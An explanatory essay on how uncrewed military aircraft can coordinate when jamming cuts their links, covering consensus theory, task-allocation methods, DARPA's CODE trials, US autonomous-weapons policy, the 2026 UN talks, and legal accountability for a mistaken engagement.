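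General A sends General B the message "attack at dawn", and it arrives. A won't attack without knowing that it arrived, so B sends the messenger back with an acknowledgement. B then doesn't know whether the acknowledgement arrived, so A has to acknowledge that too. Even if the messenger gets through every time, the generals never reach a point at which both can safely attack.

The proof works backwards from the last message. Suppose some exchange of messages guarantees a joint attack, and take the one that needs the fewest deliveries. The sender of the last message attacks without finding out whether it arrived, so he would also attack if it got lost. Since the generals only attack together, the receiver must attack in that case too. The exchange would therefore work without the last delivery, which contradicts the assumption that it needs the fewest deliveries. An exchange with no deliveries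 can't work either, because B would never have heard of the plan.

The generals lack common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Each delivered message adds at most one of these levels. Halpern and Moses prove that a guaranteed joint attack requires common knowledge of the attack. They also prove that messages sent over an unreliable link cannot make anything common knowledge that would not have become so without them. The same holds if every message eventually arrives but the delay has no limit. When messages can be lost, the generals cannot even guarantee that if one attacks, the other will eventually attack.

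All of this concerns what can be guaranteed. Halpern and Moses add that the generals can still make a joint attack very likely if they know enough about how often messages get lost.

### Confirming a message or repeating it

Suppose the patrol's two uncrewed aircraft, A and B, have to approach a contact together because one alone would probably not survive. Each message has a 10% chance of getting lost. A proposes a time and B acknowledges it. B goes if it receives the proposal, and A goes if it receives the acknowledgement. Both messages arrive 81% of the time. Another 9% of the time, only the proposal arrives, and B goes alone.

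B could instead wait for a further confirmation from A. The table shows what happens as the chain gets longer.

| Messages in the chain | Both go | Only one goes | Neither goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal only (A goes in any case) | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Proposal and acknowledgement | 81% | 9% | 10% |
| With a further confirmation | 73% | 8% | 19% |
| Ten messages | 35% | 4% | 61% |

However long the chain of messages, the last one has a 10% chance of getting lost, so one in ten of the approaches that go ahead involves only one aircraft. Extra confirmations mainly increase how often neither aircraft goes. A chain of any length is worthwhile as long as the loss from a lone approach is less than nine times the gain from a joint one.

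Repeating each message helps much more. If the aircraft send every message three times and the losses are independent, all three copies get lost one time in a thousand. With a proposal and an acknowledgement, both aircraft go 99.8% of the time and one goes alone 0.1% of the time. More copies reduce that figure further but never to zero. The acknowledgement is still useful because A can stop repeating the proposal once it receives one.

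Jamming makes this calculation too optimistic because the losses are no longer independent. If a jammer blocks the link for ten seconds, it blocks every copy sent during that time, so three copies may be no more likely to get through than one.

### Waiting or acting when the network splits

The generals want to act at the same moment. Platforms also need to agree on facts, such as the identity of a track, and here the CAP theorem applies. When a network splits into groups that cannot exchange messages, no service can guarantee both consistency and availability. A service is consistent if every computer in it gives the answer that a single central computer would have given. It is available if every request eventually gets an answer. Eric Brewer proposed the theorem in 2000 for web services, and Gilbert and Lynch explain the proof in *Perspectives on the CAP Theorem*.

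For example, track 4217 has the identity "hostile" when jamming cuts an uncrewed aircraft off from the warship. A minute later, the warship's crew may or may not have corrected it to "friendly". The aircraft receives no data in either case, so it cannot tell which happened. It can wait for the link to return, or it can act on "hostile" and risk being wrong. It faces the same choice when the link is working but a message is late, because it cannot tell a late message from one that will never arrive.

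Database engineers already knew of this trade-off in the 1970s, according to *A Critique of the CAP Theorem* (2015). A system that must always behave like a single copy of its data may have to delay operations until the network is reconnected. A bank can often accept that delay. The patrol's contact is four minutes from the ship when the link fails, so if the aircraft waits longer than that, it has in effect decided not to engage.

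Gilbert and Lynch describe compromises that apply fairly well to armed platforms. A system can accept data up to a certain age. Their example is an airline that takes bookings on slightly old data while a flight is nearly empty but needs exact data as it fills up. Similarly, prior orders could let a platform accept a three-minute-old identity far from any civil airway but require a fresh one near it. A system can also require current data for some operations but not others. A web shop may show an out-of-date stock list but needs correct records when a customer pays, and a cut-off aircraft could keep tracking with old data but need current data to fire. The comparison is limited because a missile strike, unlike a mistaken sale, cannot be reversed.

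A third compromise lets a group decide only if it contains a majority of the platforms. If three of the patrol's five platforms can still reach each other, they can reassign contacts without risking conflicting assignments from the other two. But if those two are the armed aircraft, the armed aircraft have to wait. The rule also fails if an attack destroys three platforms. The two survivors could safely decide, but they would wait because they could not tell whether the others were destroyed or just silent.

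### How two halves make opposite mistakes

Suppose four uncrewed aircraft split into a northern half, A and B, and a southern half, C and D. Under their rule, the aircraft nearest to a contact takes it. In the last picture they all shared, A was 30 kilometres from a contact, D was 32, and B and C were much further away. After the split, each half has current positions for its own aircraft but only the old distances for the other half.

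| After the split | Northern half compares | Southern half compares | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both fly closer: A to 20 km, D to 22 km | A's 20 km with D's old 32 km, so A takes the contact | D's 22 km with A's old 30 km, so D takes the contact | Two aircraft go after one contact |
| Both turn away: A to 40 km, D to 42 km | A's 40 km with D's old 32 km, so A leaves it to D | D's 42 km with A's old 30 km, so D leaves it to A | Nobody goes |

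Every aircraft applied the rule correctly. Each half could predict where the other half's aircraft had flown since the split, but only until one of them turned unexpectedly.

A force can choose whether to risk more duplicates or more gaps. If each half takes every contact that it has not recently heard the other claim, duplicates become common and gaps rare. That suits tracking, where a duplicate uses some extra fuel and attention. For firing, a commander might prefer gaps, at least while the warship can still defend itself.

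### Dividing up contacts by auction

While messages still get through, platforms can divide up tasks by bidding for them. A widely used method is the consensus-based bundle algorithm, from *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009). Each platform first builds its own ordered list of tasks, adding whichever task raises its score most. *Consensus Based Task Allocation for Angles-Only Local Catalog Maintenance of Satellite Systems* (2026) points out that these lists often overlap because the platforms build them without communicating.

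The platforms then exchange bids, and the highest bid for each task wins. A platform that loses a task drops it, along with every task it added afterwards, because it had scored those assuming it would also do the lost one. It then refills its list, and the rounds continue until nothing changes.

Suppose A would score 10 for contact X and 8 for contact Y, while B would score 9 for X and 3 for Y, and each can take only one. Both bid for X, A wins, and B takes Y, for a total of 13. The best division would have given Y to A and X to B, for a total of 17. If neither had received the other's bid, both would have gone after X, leaving Y uncovered.

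Choi and colleagues prove that, under reasonable assumptions about the scores, the process ends without conflicts, even if the platforms' pictures of the situation differ. If taking on more tasks never makes a further task more valuable, the total score is also at least half of the best possible. Both results hold only if the bids eventually arrive. An assignment without conflicts can still be bad, for instance if the "contact" that A won is a false track.

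### What message loss does to allocation

Lott and Honary (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication*, simulated six allocation methods. Four robots had to visit ten known places on a grid. In one test of five of the methods, the robots stood still and tried to agree on a complete assignment, with every place on exactly one robot's route. The assignment counted as stable if it then stayed the same for a set number of rounds. The table gives the results out of 100 attempts.

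| How the robots divide up the places | Stable, no messages lost | Complete at some point, half of messages lost | Stable, half of messages lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A version of the bundle auction for delayed messages | 98 | 35 | 9 |
| Comparing how much each place adds to a robot's route | 70 | 18 | 3 |
| Exchanging and improving plans for the whole team | 100 | 5 | 4 |
| Predicting the other robots' plans and checking them by message | 100 | 100 | 100 |
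| Calculating the whole assignment separately on each robot | 100 | 100 | 100 |

With the last method, the robots send no messages about the assignment. Every robot has the same list of places and starting positions and does the same calculation, so they all get the same answer. Message loss could not affect the method in this test because the robots had all the data they needed from the start.

In the main test, the robots moved, and reports of where they had been could get lost. With the same method, they then made an average of 1.7 duplicate visits per mission over poor links. Even the best methods produced more than one. Identical calculations can therefore replace messages about who does what, but not messages about what has happened since the start. The answers can also differ if the robots' data differ slightly. If two assignments are almost equally good, a contact that two aircraft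 place 100 metres apart may be enough to make them choose differently. (Consensus filters bring such estimates closer together, but they need repeated messages to do it.)

With 40% of messages lost, the longest route any robot had to travel grew by only 11 to 13% with the two methods that were fastest on this measure. For surveillance, where a second look at a ship does little harm, imperfect agreement may be acceptable. The simulation is weaker evidence about weapons, because the places stayed where they were, nobody had to identify anything, and messages that prevented collisions always got through. Studies with real hardware have also found that poor links affect how well robots divide up tasks, according to *Bundle Length Tradeoffs in Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communications* (2026).

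### Planning for what the others may have seen

Allocation methods divide an existing list of tasks among the platforms. Planning a whole mission is harder, because each platform will see things that the others do not. The standard model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process. It contains the possible states of the world, the actions available to each platform, the probability of each outcome, what each platform may observe, and one score for the whole team. A plan specifies what each platform does after every possible sequence of its own observations. Prior orders are a simple plan of this kind, written by people.

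The number of possible plans grows extremely fast with the number of decisions. Suppose an aircraft has two possible actions at each decision and makes one of two possible observations between decisions. A plan for three decisions must cover seven situations: one before any observation, two after the first and four after the second. That gives 128 possible plans for one aircraft and 16,384 combinations of plans for two aircraft. With five decisions, there are 31 situations, over two billion plans for each aircraft and about 4.6 billion billion combinations.

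A clever method can avoid trying every combination, but the savings are limited. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) proves that with two or more platforms the problem is complete for a class called nondeterministic exponential time, so no method can solve every case in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. In the worst case, the time most likely grows doubly exponentially, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially. For one platform with an incomplete view, known exact methods need only exponential time. This is because one platform can condense everything it has seen into a single estimate of the world, while each of two platforms must also allow for what the other may have seen and will therefore do.

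Some special cases are easier. If no platform's actions affect what the others can do or observe, and their combined observations reveal the full situation, the problem drops to NP-complete, according to *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011). Such problems are much less difficult, although no known method solves all of them quickly. Giving each aircraft its own area brings a mission closer to this case. These are also worst-case results about finding the best plan. A force may be satisfied with a good plan worked out on large computers before take-off.

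### DARPA's CODE flights

DARPA's Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE) programme, which ended in 2019, tested cooperation between real aircraft with poor links. Earlier flights at China Lake in California combined two real uncrewed aircraft with four virtual ones, according to GovCon Wire's *Video Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment CODE Phase 2 Flight Tests*. The aircraft changed formation, navigated without GPS and adapted to losing members of the group.

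Three weeks of ground and flight tests followed at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona, with up to six real and 24 virtual aircraft. DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) reports that a human commander gave the aircraft their objectives and supervised them at first. The testers then cut off the aircraft's communications and GPS for long periods. The aircraft kept to the intent of the mission plan and searched for and engaged targets, including some that appeared unexpectedly. Simulated air defences protected the targets.

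In the final demonstration at Yuma in February 2019, six real RQ-23 Tigersharks flew four runs with up to 14 virtual aircraft, according to DARPA (2019). Previously, an aircraft that lost contact with its operators went back to its last programmed mission. With CODE, the group could share information and change its plan when a new threat appeared. DARPA then handed the software to the US Navy's aviation command.

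In its accounts, DARPA does not say whether the testers cut communications by jamming the radios, switching them off or blocking messages in software. It describes cooperation with "minimal communication", so the aircraft probably lost contact with their commander but could still exchange some messages with each other. The flights are good evidence that a group can keep operating without contact with its commander, but weak evidence that it can coordinate without any communication.

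The Tigersharks also had about a tenth of the speed and performance of the aircraft DARPA intended the software for, so they had about ten times as long to exchange messages over the same distance. DARPA scaled the simulated threats to match, but it gives no figures for lost messages, duplicate engagements or targets that no aircraft took.

More recent evidence from the war in Ukraine mostly concerns how individual drones cope with jamming, rather than how drones agree on which of them should attack what. A Bumblebee drone, for example, can lose contact with its pilot and still hit the building he chose.

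### What platforms can settle before they leave

Halpern and Moses's result has two useful exceptions: facts the platforms have from the start and facts they read from a shared clock. When the clock shows five o'clock, it is common knowledge that it is five o'clock. A force can therefore tell two aircraft before take-off to turn for home at 14:05, and both will turn at the same time without exchanging messages. Real clocks differ slightly, so this is not strictly common knowledge, but a difference of a tenth of a second rarely matters to an aircraft. Neither aircraft can learn from the clock whether the other is still flying.

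The lost-link behaviours described earlier, such as returning or holding, work in the same way if every platform knows what the others will do. Fixed areas can also prevent most duplicates. If A takes everything north of a line and B everything south of it, they do not have to compare distances. Near the line, heading errors like the one described earlier can still leave gaps, because each aircraft may place a distant contact in the other's area. Letting the areas overlap by a few kilometres turns these gaps into duplicates. But if an opponent shoots down B, nobody covers the south.

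Aircraft that have lost their links can also keep to a limit on total shots, even though they cannot count each other's launches. Suppose a commander wants a force of 40 aircraft to fire no more than ten missiles in total after losing their links. The commander can give ten of them permission to fire one missile each. The limit then holds however badly the links fail, but if a contact is equally likely to approach any of the 40, the nearest aircraft has only a one-in-four chance of being allowed to fire.

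Platforms cannot use agreed behaviour to share something that only one of them has discovered. If A sees an airliner behind the contact, it can hold its own fire but cannot ensure that B does the same. The force could require each permission to fire to lapse unless a new message renews it. If a renewal is due every ten seconds and the permission lapses after three consecutive misses, random loss of 10% of messages will rarely interrupt it, and A or the warship can stop B by ceasing to send renewals. An opponent can also stop B by blocking the renewals for 30 seconds. If the permission continues until someone cancels it, jamming no longer disarms B, but it can block the warning about the airliner.

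## What rules allow and who answers for an engagement

No treaty settles whether a permission to fire should lapse when renewals stop arriving or continue until someone cancels it. Armed forces decide this under their own policies and the general law of war, which applies whether or not a weapon is autonomous.

### The American directive

The best-known national policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and replaced in January 2023. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In June 2026, President Trump ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September. By early December, there appeared to be no public report that the Pentagon had issued one, so the 2023 text is probably still in force.

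The directive does not require a person to approve each shot. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted that the phrase "human in the loop" had never appeared in Pentagon policy, and the 2023 text does not use it either. A Pentagon official who said in 2026 that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions was describing a practice that the directive does not require. Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the policy in 2023, said that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

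The directive also doesn't specify when the human judgement must occur. A captain exercises it when he approves a shot, and a commander arguably does too when he writes careful orders before a mission. The policy therefore allows all three answers to who should decide. They differ in how much scrutiny the weapon needs first, which depends on whether it counts as autonomous.

A weapon that can select and engage targets without further action by an operator counts as autonomous even if an operator is watching and can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A specific group can be a particular flight of enemy aircraft but not all aircraft of a certain model. Software in a semi-autonomous weapon may find, track, identify and rank possible targets and time the shot, as long as an operator chooses what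 to attack.

The definitions would probably sort the patrol's possible orders as follows.

| What the aircraft may do after losing its link | Category | Senior review needed |
|---|---|---|
| Finish an attack on a track that an operator chose | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Attack aircraft in one formation that an operator chose | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Attack any track that an officer has labelled hostile | Probably autonomous | Yes |
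| Attack any fast aircraft that does not answer the coded question | Autonomous | Yes |

The third case is the least clear. The directive defines target selection as identifying a target "for engagement". An officer who labels a track hostile has not done that, since a captain may choose not to attack it. A force could make this case like the first by having the officer also mark which hostile tracks the aircraft may attack. That would take a few seconds, and a person would then have approved the target of each shot.

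### Senior review and its exemptions

Three senior officials have to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three have to approve it again before the armed forces field it. The directive exempts four kinds of weapon:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks by striking objects, not people
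- supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again by striking objects
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, which could include some kinds of jamming.

Mines are outside the directive altogether.

The second exemption covers a warship's automatic defences and "networked defense", so an uncrewed aircraft that helps to protect the ship might qualify while its link works. But a supervised weapon is one whose operator can intervene to end an engagement, and the operator can't do that once the link is lost. A lawyer might argue that the definition depends only on how the system was designed, but that would be hard to defend if the force had always planned to let the aircraft fire without its link.

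Regional commanders also need specific approval before they use or modify a weapon in a way that falls outside the exemptions. An officer therefore cannot switch on a mode in which the aircraft chooses targets just because jamming is heavy.

These safeguards have gaps. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. In 2019, the Congressional Research Service knew of no weapon that had gone through the review, according to Human Rights Watch (2023). Developers may have stayed within the exemptions, or the Pentagon may have kept reviews secret. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic adds that the directive does not bind the CIA, which has also used armed drones.

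### The missing sentence about lost links

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) explicitly required designers to make sure that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms would not select new targets when communications were degraded or lost. The 2023 version does not state this requirement.

The nearest rule in the 2023 text is more general. It requires a weapon to complete its engagements within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intend. If the weapon cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator. An aircraft without a link can only end the engagement.

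Leaving out the sentence probably changes less than it seems to. An aircraft that selects new targets after losing its link is autonomous by definition, so it needs senior review unless an exemption applies, though the reviewers can approve it. The directive lists jamming as a cause of failure and says that minimising failures "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". Supporters of prior orders could quote that passage against anyone who says a platform that has lost its link must always hold its fire.

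### The memorandum of June 2026

President Trump ordered the update to the directive in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which he signed on 5 June. The memorandum requires the Pentagon to review the directive every year and ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". It also calls for removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. A classified annex was due within the same 90 days, so part of the policy may never become public.

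The memorandum requires AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, but it does not repeat the standard of human judgement. The updated directive will have to explain whether limits set before take-off are enough to make an aircraft controllable after it loses its link.

The section on accountability makes commanders and agency heads answerable for protecting free speech, privacy and other civil liberties, but it does not cover who answers for a missile fired at the wrong aircraft.

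One week later, Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that weaker safeguards and rushed reviews would risk friendly fire. He suggested that an opponent might manipulate a hastily fielded weapon to cause such an incident, because an ally that lost soldiers or civilians might close its bases to American forces. He also asked how the Pentagon would prevent friendly fire caused by software that only recommends targets. That question is reasonable because people approved the shots in the Gettysburg and Patriot cases based on what a computer showed them.

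Existing guidance does not always reach the engineers. In October 2026, GAO published a survey of officials in charge of ten Pentagon AI projects, some of which were meant to identify targets. Four officials said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously once it was in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The ten were a small sample of more than 300 projects, and some were at an early stage. The office that teaches these principles had filled three of its ten posts.

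### The dispute over the word "autonomous"

In July 2026, Noah Tan argued in Just Security that the Pentagon should update its definitions instead of overhauling them. He thought the underlying problem was a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

In January, Hegseth ordered that AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon then took what the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic's chief executive said the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force. The June memorandum takes the government's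 side by barring any company from having the power to block or disable an AI system on which American forces depend.

The American directive has no "fully autonomous" category. A ban on "fully autonomous weapons" could therefore cover only aircraft that choose targets unsupervised, or it could also cover a ship's automatic defences, which the directive classes as autonomous even while the crew watches. Manufacturers sometimes use "autonomous" even more loosely. Boeing called the Woomera missile shot autonomous, but under the American definition it was semi-autonomous because an operator had authorised an attack on that particular target.

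A narrow definition lets more weapons avoid senior review, but a broad one could delay the use of defences that ships have had for decades. The definition would therefore be more useful if it were based on which choices a person had made about a particular target and how long ago. The present text covers the choices but not their timing.

### British, NATO and Australian policy

America's allies use different words for the human role, and The Cove, a professional site of the Australian Army, compares several of them. A British defence publication from 2024 requires "appropriate human oversight", while a wider British policy speaks of "meaningful human control". NATO's principles, adopted in 2021 and revised in 2024, call for appropriate judgement and care, and for clear human responsibility. Australia did not join the 42 states that backed meaningful human control in September 2025, and takes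 a more permissive position.

These phrases could lead to different answers about what is allowed when a link is lost. A commander can exercise judgement in advance, but oversight and control both suggest that someone can still watch or intervene. A British lawyer might therefore object to an order that an American lawyer accepts. But the British policy also refers to human involvement that fits the context, which could include limits set beforehand.

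The difference matters most when allies share aircraft. A British crew taking over an American uncrewed aircraft might first have to remove any permission in its prior orders to choose targets after losing its link. A force can settle this before a mission, but can hardly do so during a handover.

### The UN talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. The convention restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs, and its members can add protocols on new kinds of weapons. They decide by consensus, so any one state can block a proposal.

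Before the convention's Seventh Review Conference in November 2026, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement to prohibit or restrict such weapons. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russia's procedural objections also forced the cancellation of several formal meetings that week.

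The delegates reached a compromise early on 21 November after overnight talks. A group of government experts will develop an "instrument" over the next two years and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calling this a "significant achievement". The secretary-general, however, had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026, and the ICRC said the conference had missed an opportunity.

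The Swiss chair expects the work to help determine which autonomous weapons the law already prohibits and which ones states may use under regulation. The ICRC's proposal has the same two parts. An agreement with these parts could ban the patrol's aircraft from searching for anything that fits a vague description, but let them finish an attack on a chosen track.

In a UN General Assembly committee in October, 163 states had supported a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. The General Assembly votes by majority, so supporters could start talks there without Russian or American consent. Countries banned anti-personnel mines through a separate treaty in 1997 after talks under the convention had produced weaker rules. But a new treaty would bind only the states that joined it, and the three main opponents make or use many of the weapons it would cover.

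### Distinction, proportionality and precaution

Until there is such a treaty, most of the questions fall under the general law of war. Its main written rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts its basic duties as customary law. Many of the protocol's detailed rules concern civilians on land. For fighting at sea and in the air, it requires "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian deaths, alongside the other rules that apply there.

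The duty of distinction allows attacks only on military targets. A captain who approves each shot applies this duty to one contact, while a commander who writes orders in advance applies it to a description and has to predict what will match it hours later. In the earlier example with civil traffic, "any aircraft that does not answer the coded question" matched about 62 harmless aircraft as well as 10 hostile ones. A commander who knew those figures and still issued the order could hardly claim that it distinguished between them. A description that matches one harmless aircraft for every 100 hostile ones is harder to judge, because the law sets no permitted error rate.

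Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. This is hard to judge when writing orders in advance. Suppose that in one encounter out of 100, an airliner is so close to the target that the missile might hit it instead. When the commander writes the orders, he can weigh only a 1% chance of this. At the moment of firing, a person with a good picture could usually tell whether an airliner is that close. The commander has accepted the average risk without judging the specific encounter that puts passengers in danger.

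He can replace the missing judgement with a strict rule, such as holding fire whenever another aircraft is within 20 kilometres of the target. The rule prevents some lawful shots, because a captain on the spot might decide that an airliner 15 kilometres away was safe. It also works only if the uncrewed aircraft's radar detects the airliner. But a person has made the moral choice beforehand, and the software only has to measure a distance.

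Precaution includes doing what is feasible to verify a target and calling off an attack when the target proves to be civilian. After the link fails, someone on the warship may learn that the contact is an airliner and have no way to call off the aircraft sent to attack it. Supporters of prior orders can argue that the law requires only what is feasible, and that the opponent's jamming has made cancellation impossible. This is a good argument if the jamming was a surprise, but a force that expects jamming has to plan for it, for example with short permissions, more checks on board or permissions that lapse without renewal. The duty of precaution therefore favours permissions that lapse, even though jamming can also end them by blocking renewal.

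There is also disagreement about what counts as the attack. If it begins when the commander issues the orders, one assessment could cover every shot fired under them. If each launch is a separate attack, someone arguably has to assess each one, which is closer to the ICRC's view that combatants must judge every attack in its context. The first reading is plausible when the orders cover ten minutes in a small zone of open sea, but much weaker when they cover a three-hour search across busy airways.

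### Who answers for a wrong shot

Suppose that, in the patrol's encounter, an allied country operates the uncrewed vessel, whose radar has tracked a real attacker since it left an enemy airfield. The radar loses the attacker, and the vessel's software attaches the old track number to an airliner flying around a storm, without reporting the gap. An officer in the control aircraft sees that the track began at the enemy airfield and labels it hostile. Ten seconds later, jamming cuts the links. The uncrewed aircraft's prior orders allow it to fire at any track that an officer has recently labelled hostile, and half a minute later it shoots down the airliner.

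The warship's captain approved the prior orders, so he has to explain their limits. Investigators would ask why he allowed a weapon to be released on a single officer's label, and whether he knew that the vessel sometimes swapped tracks. US doctrine holds commanders responsible for following the law of war whatever automated tools they use. In criminal law, a commander may also be guilty if he knew or should have known that his subordinates were committing crimes and failed to stop them. That rule fits this case poorly, because software cannot commit a crime and the officer made an honest mistake.

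The captain may not have written the orders himself. In September 2026, Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite the US military's scattered drone programmes. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that it is supposed to start work by October 2027 and that its mission is to build and sustain uncrewed forces. The president could set it up under existing law, but some of its planned powers may need new legislation, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. If the command wrote standard lost-link orders for every force, a bad description could spread to all of them at once. A captain who used a standard order would still have to check that it suited the waters he was operating in, but its drafters should have to answer for faults he could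 not have found.

The officer in the control aircraft answers for the label. The US directive requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates such weapons to use appropriate care. The label may have been reasonable if the display showed an unbroken track from an enemy airfield, but probably was not if a matching civil flight plan was on another screen. Under these prior orders, the label came close to an order to fire, so the captain should have told the officer beforehand what it would trigger.

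The ally supplied the wrong track but may have intended it only for surveillance. The quality value on Link 16 would not have revealed the error, because the airliner's position was accurate. The vessel's operators are at fault if they knew about the swaps and told nobody. If they did not know, more blame falls on whoever allowed the vessel's tracks to support a weapon without testing them for that purpose. Under international law, a state that assists another's unlawful act is generally responsible only if it knew the circumstances, so an honest error would not normally make the ally complicit.

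The designer wrote software that hid a gap, which is not a war crime if it was a mistake. Suing the designer's company would be difficult in the United States. Relatives of people killed on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the US government and companies that helped build the Vincennes's combat system, but an American appeals court dismissed the case in 1992 because the claims arose from combat. The officials who tested and accepted the software share the blame if they never tried it on crossing aircraft.

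Whatever happens to these individuals, the state whose aircraft fired is responsible for what its armed forces do. It may have to pay compensation if the shot broke international law, and it can choose to pay even if it denies breaking the law. In 1996, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of those killed on Flight 655, without accepting legal liability.

### Whether there is an accountability gap

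The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that when an autonomous weapon commits what would otherwise be a war crime, there may be nobody who can fairly be held responsible. The programmer did not intend it, the commander could not predict it, and punishing a machine makes no sense. Human Rights Watch shares the concern. The airliner example makes the problem look worse, since four people or groups each made a small error and perhaps none of them acted badly enough to be convicted of a crime.

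Those who reject the idea of a gap reply that people choose to build, approve and launch every weapon, and can do so carelessly. Military law can often punish carelessness even when no war crime occurred. A commander who sends out an aircraft whose behaviour he cannot predict has already made a blameworthy decision, whatever the aircraft then does.

Cases involving crewed systems also weaken the claim that autonomy creates the gap. No one faced a court martial for shooting down Flight 655. After the Black Hawk shootdown in 1994, a court martial tried only one officer, a member of the E-3's crew, and acquitted him. People made every decision in both cases, but the errors were spread across a crew and its equipment. Shared pictures by themselves cause much of the difficulty of assigning responsibility, because the person who fires relies on the work of many others.

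Prior orders still make a particular shot harder to investigate, because there is nobody to question about it. A force can partly compensate by naming one officer to answer for each set of orders, and by recording who labelled every track, which platform supplied it and which software version was running. The US directive already requires technology and data sources that the relevant personnel can audit. But an aircraft that has lost its link has to store the last part of that record on board, and if an opponent shoots it down before the link returns, investigators may never learn what it detected before it fired.
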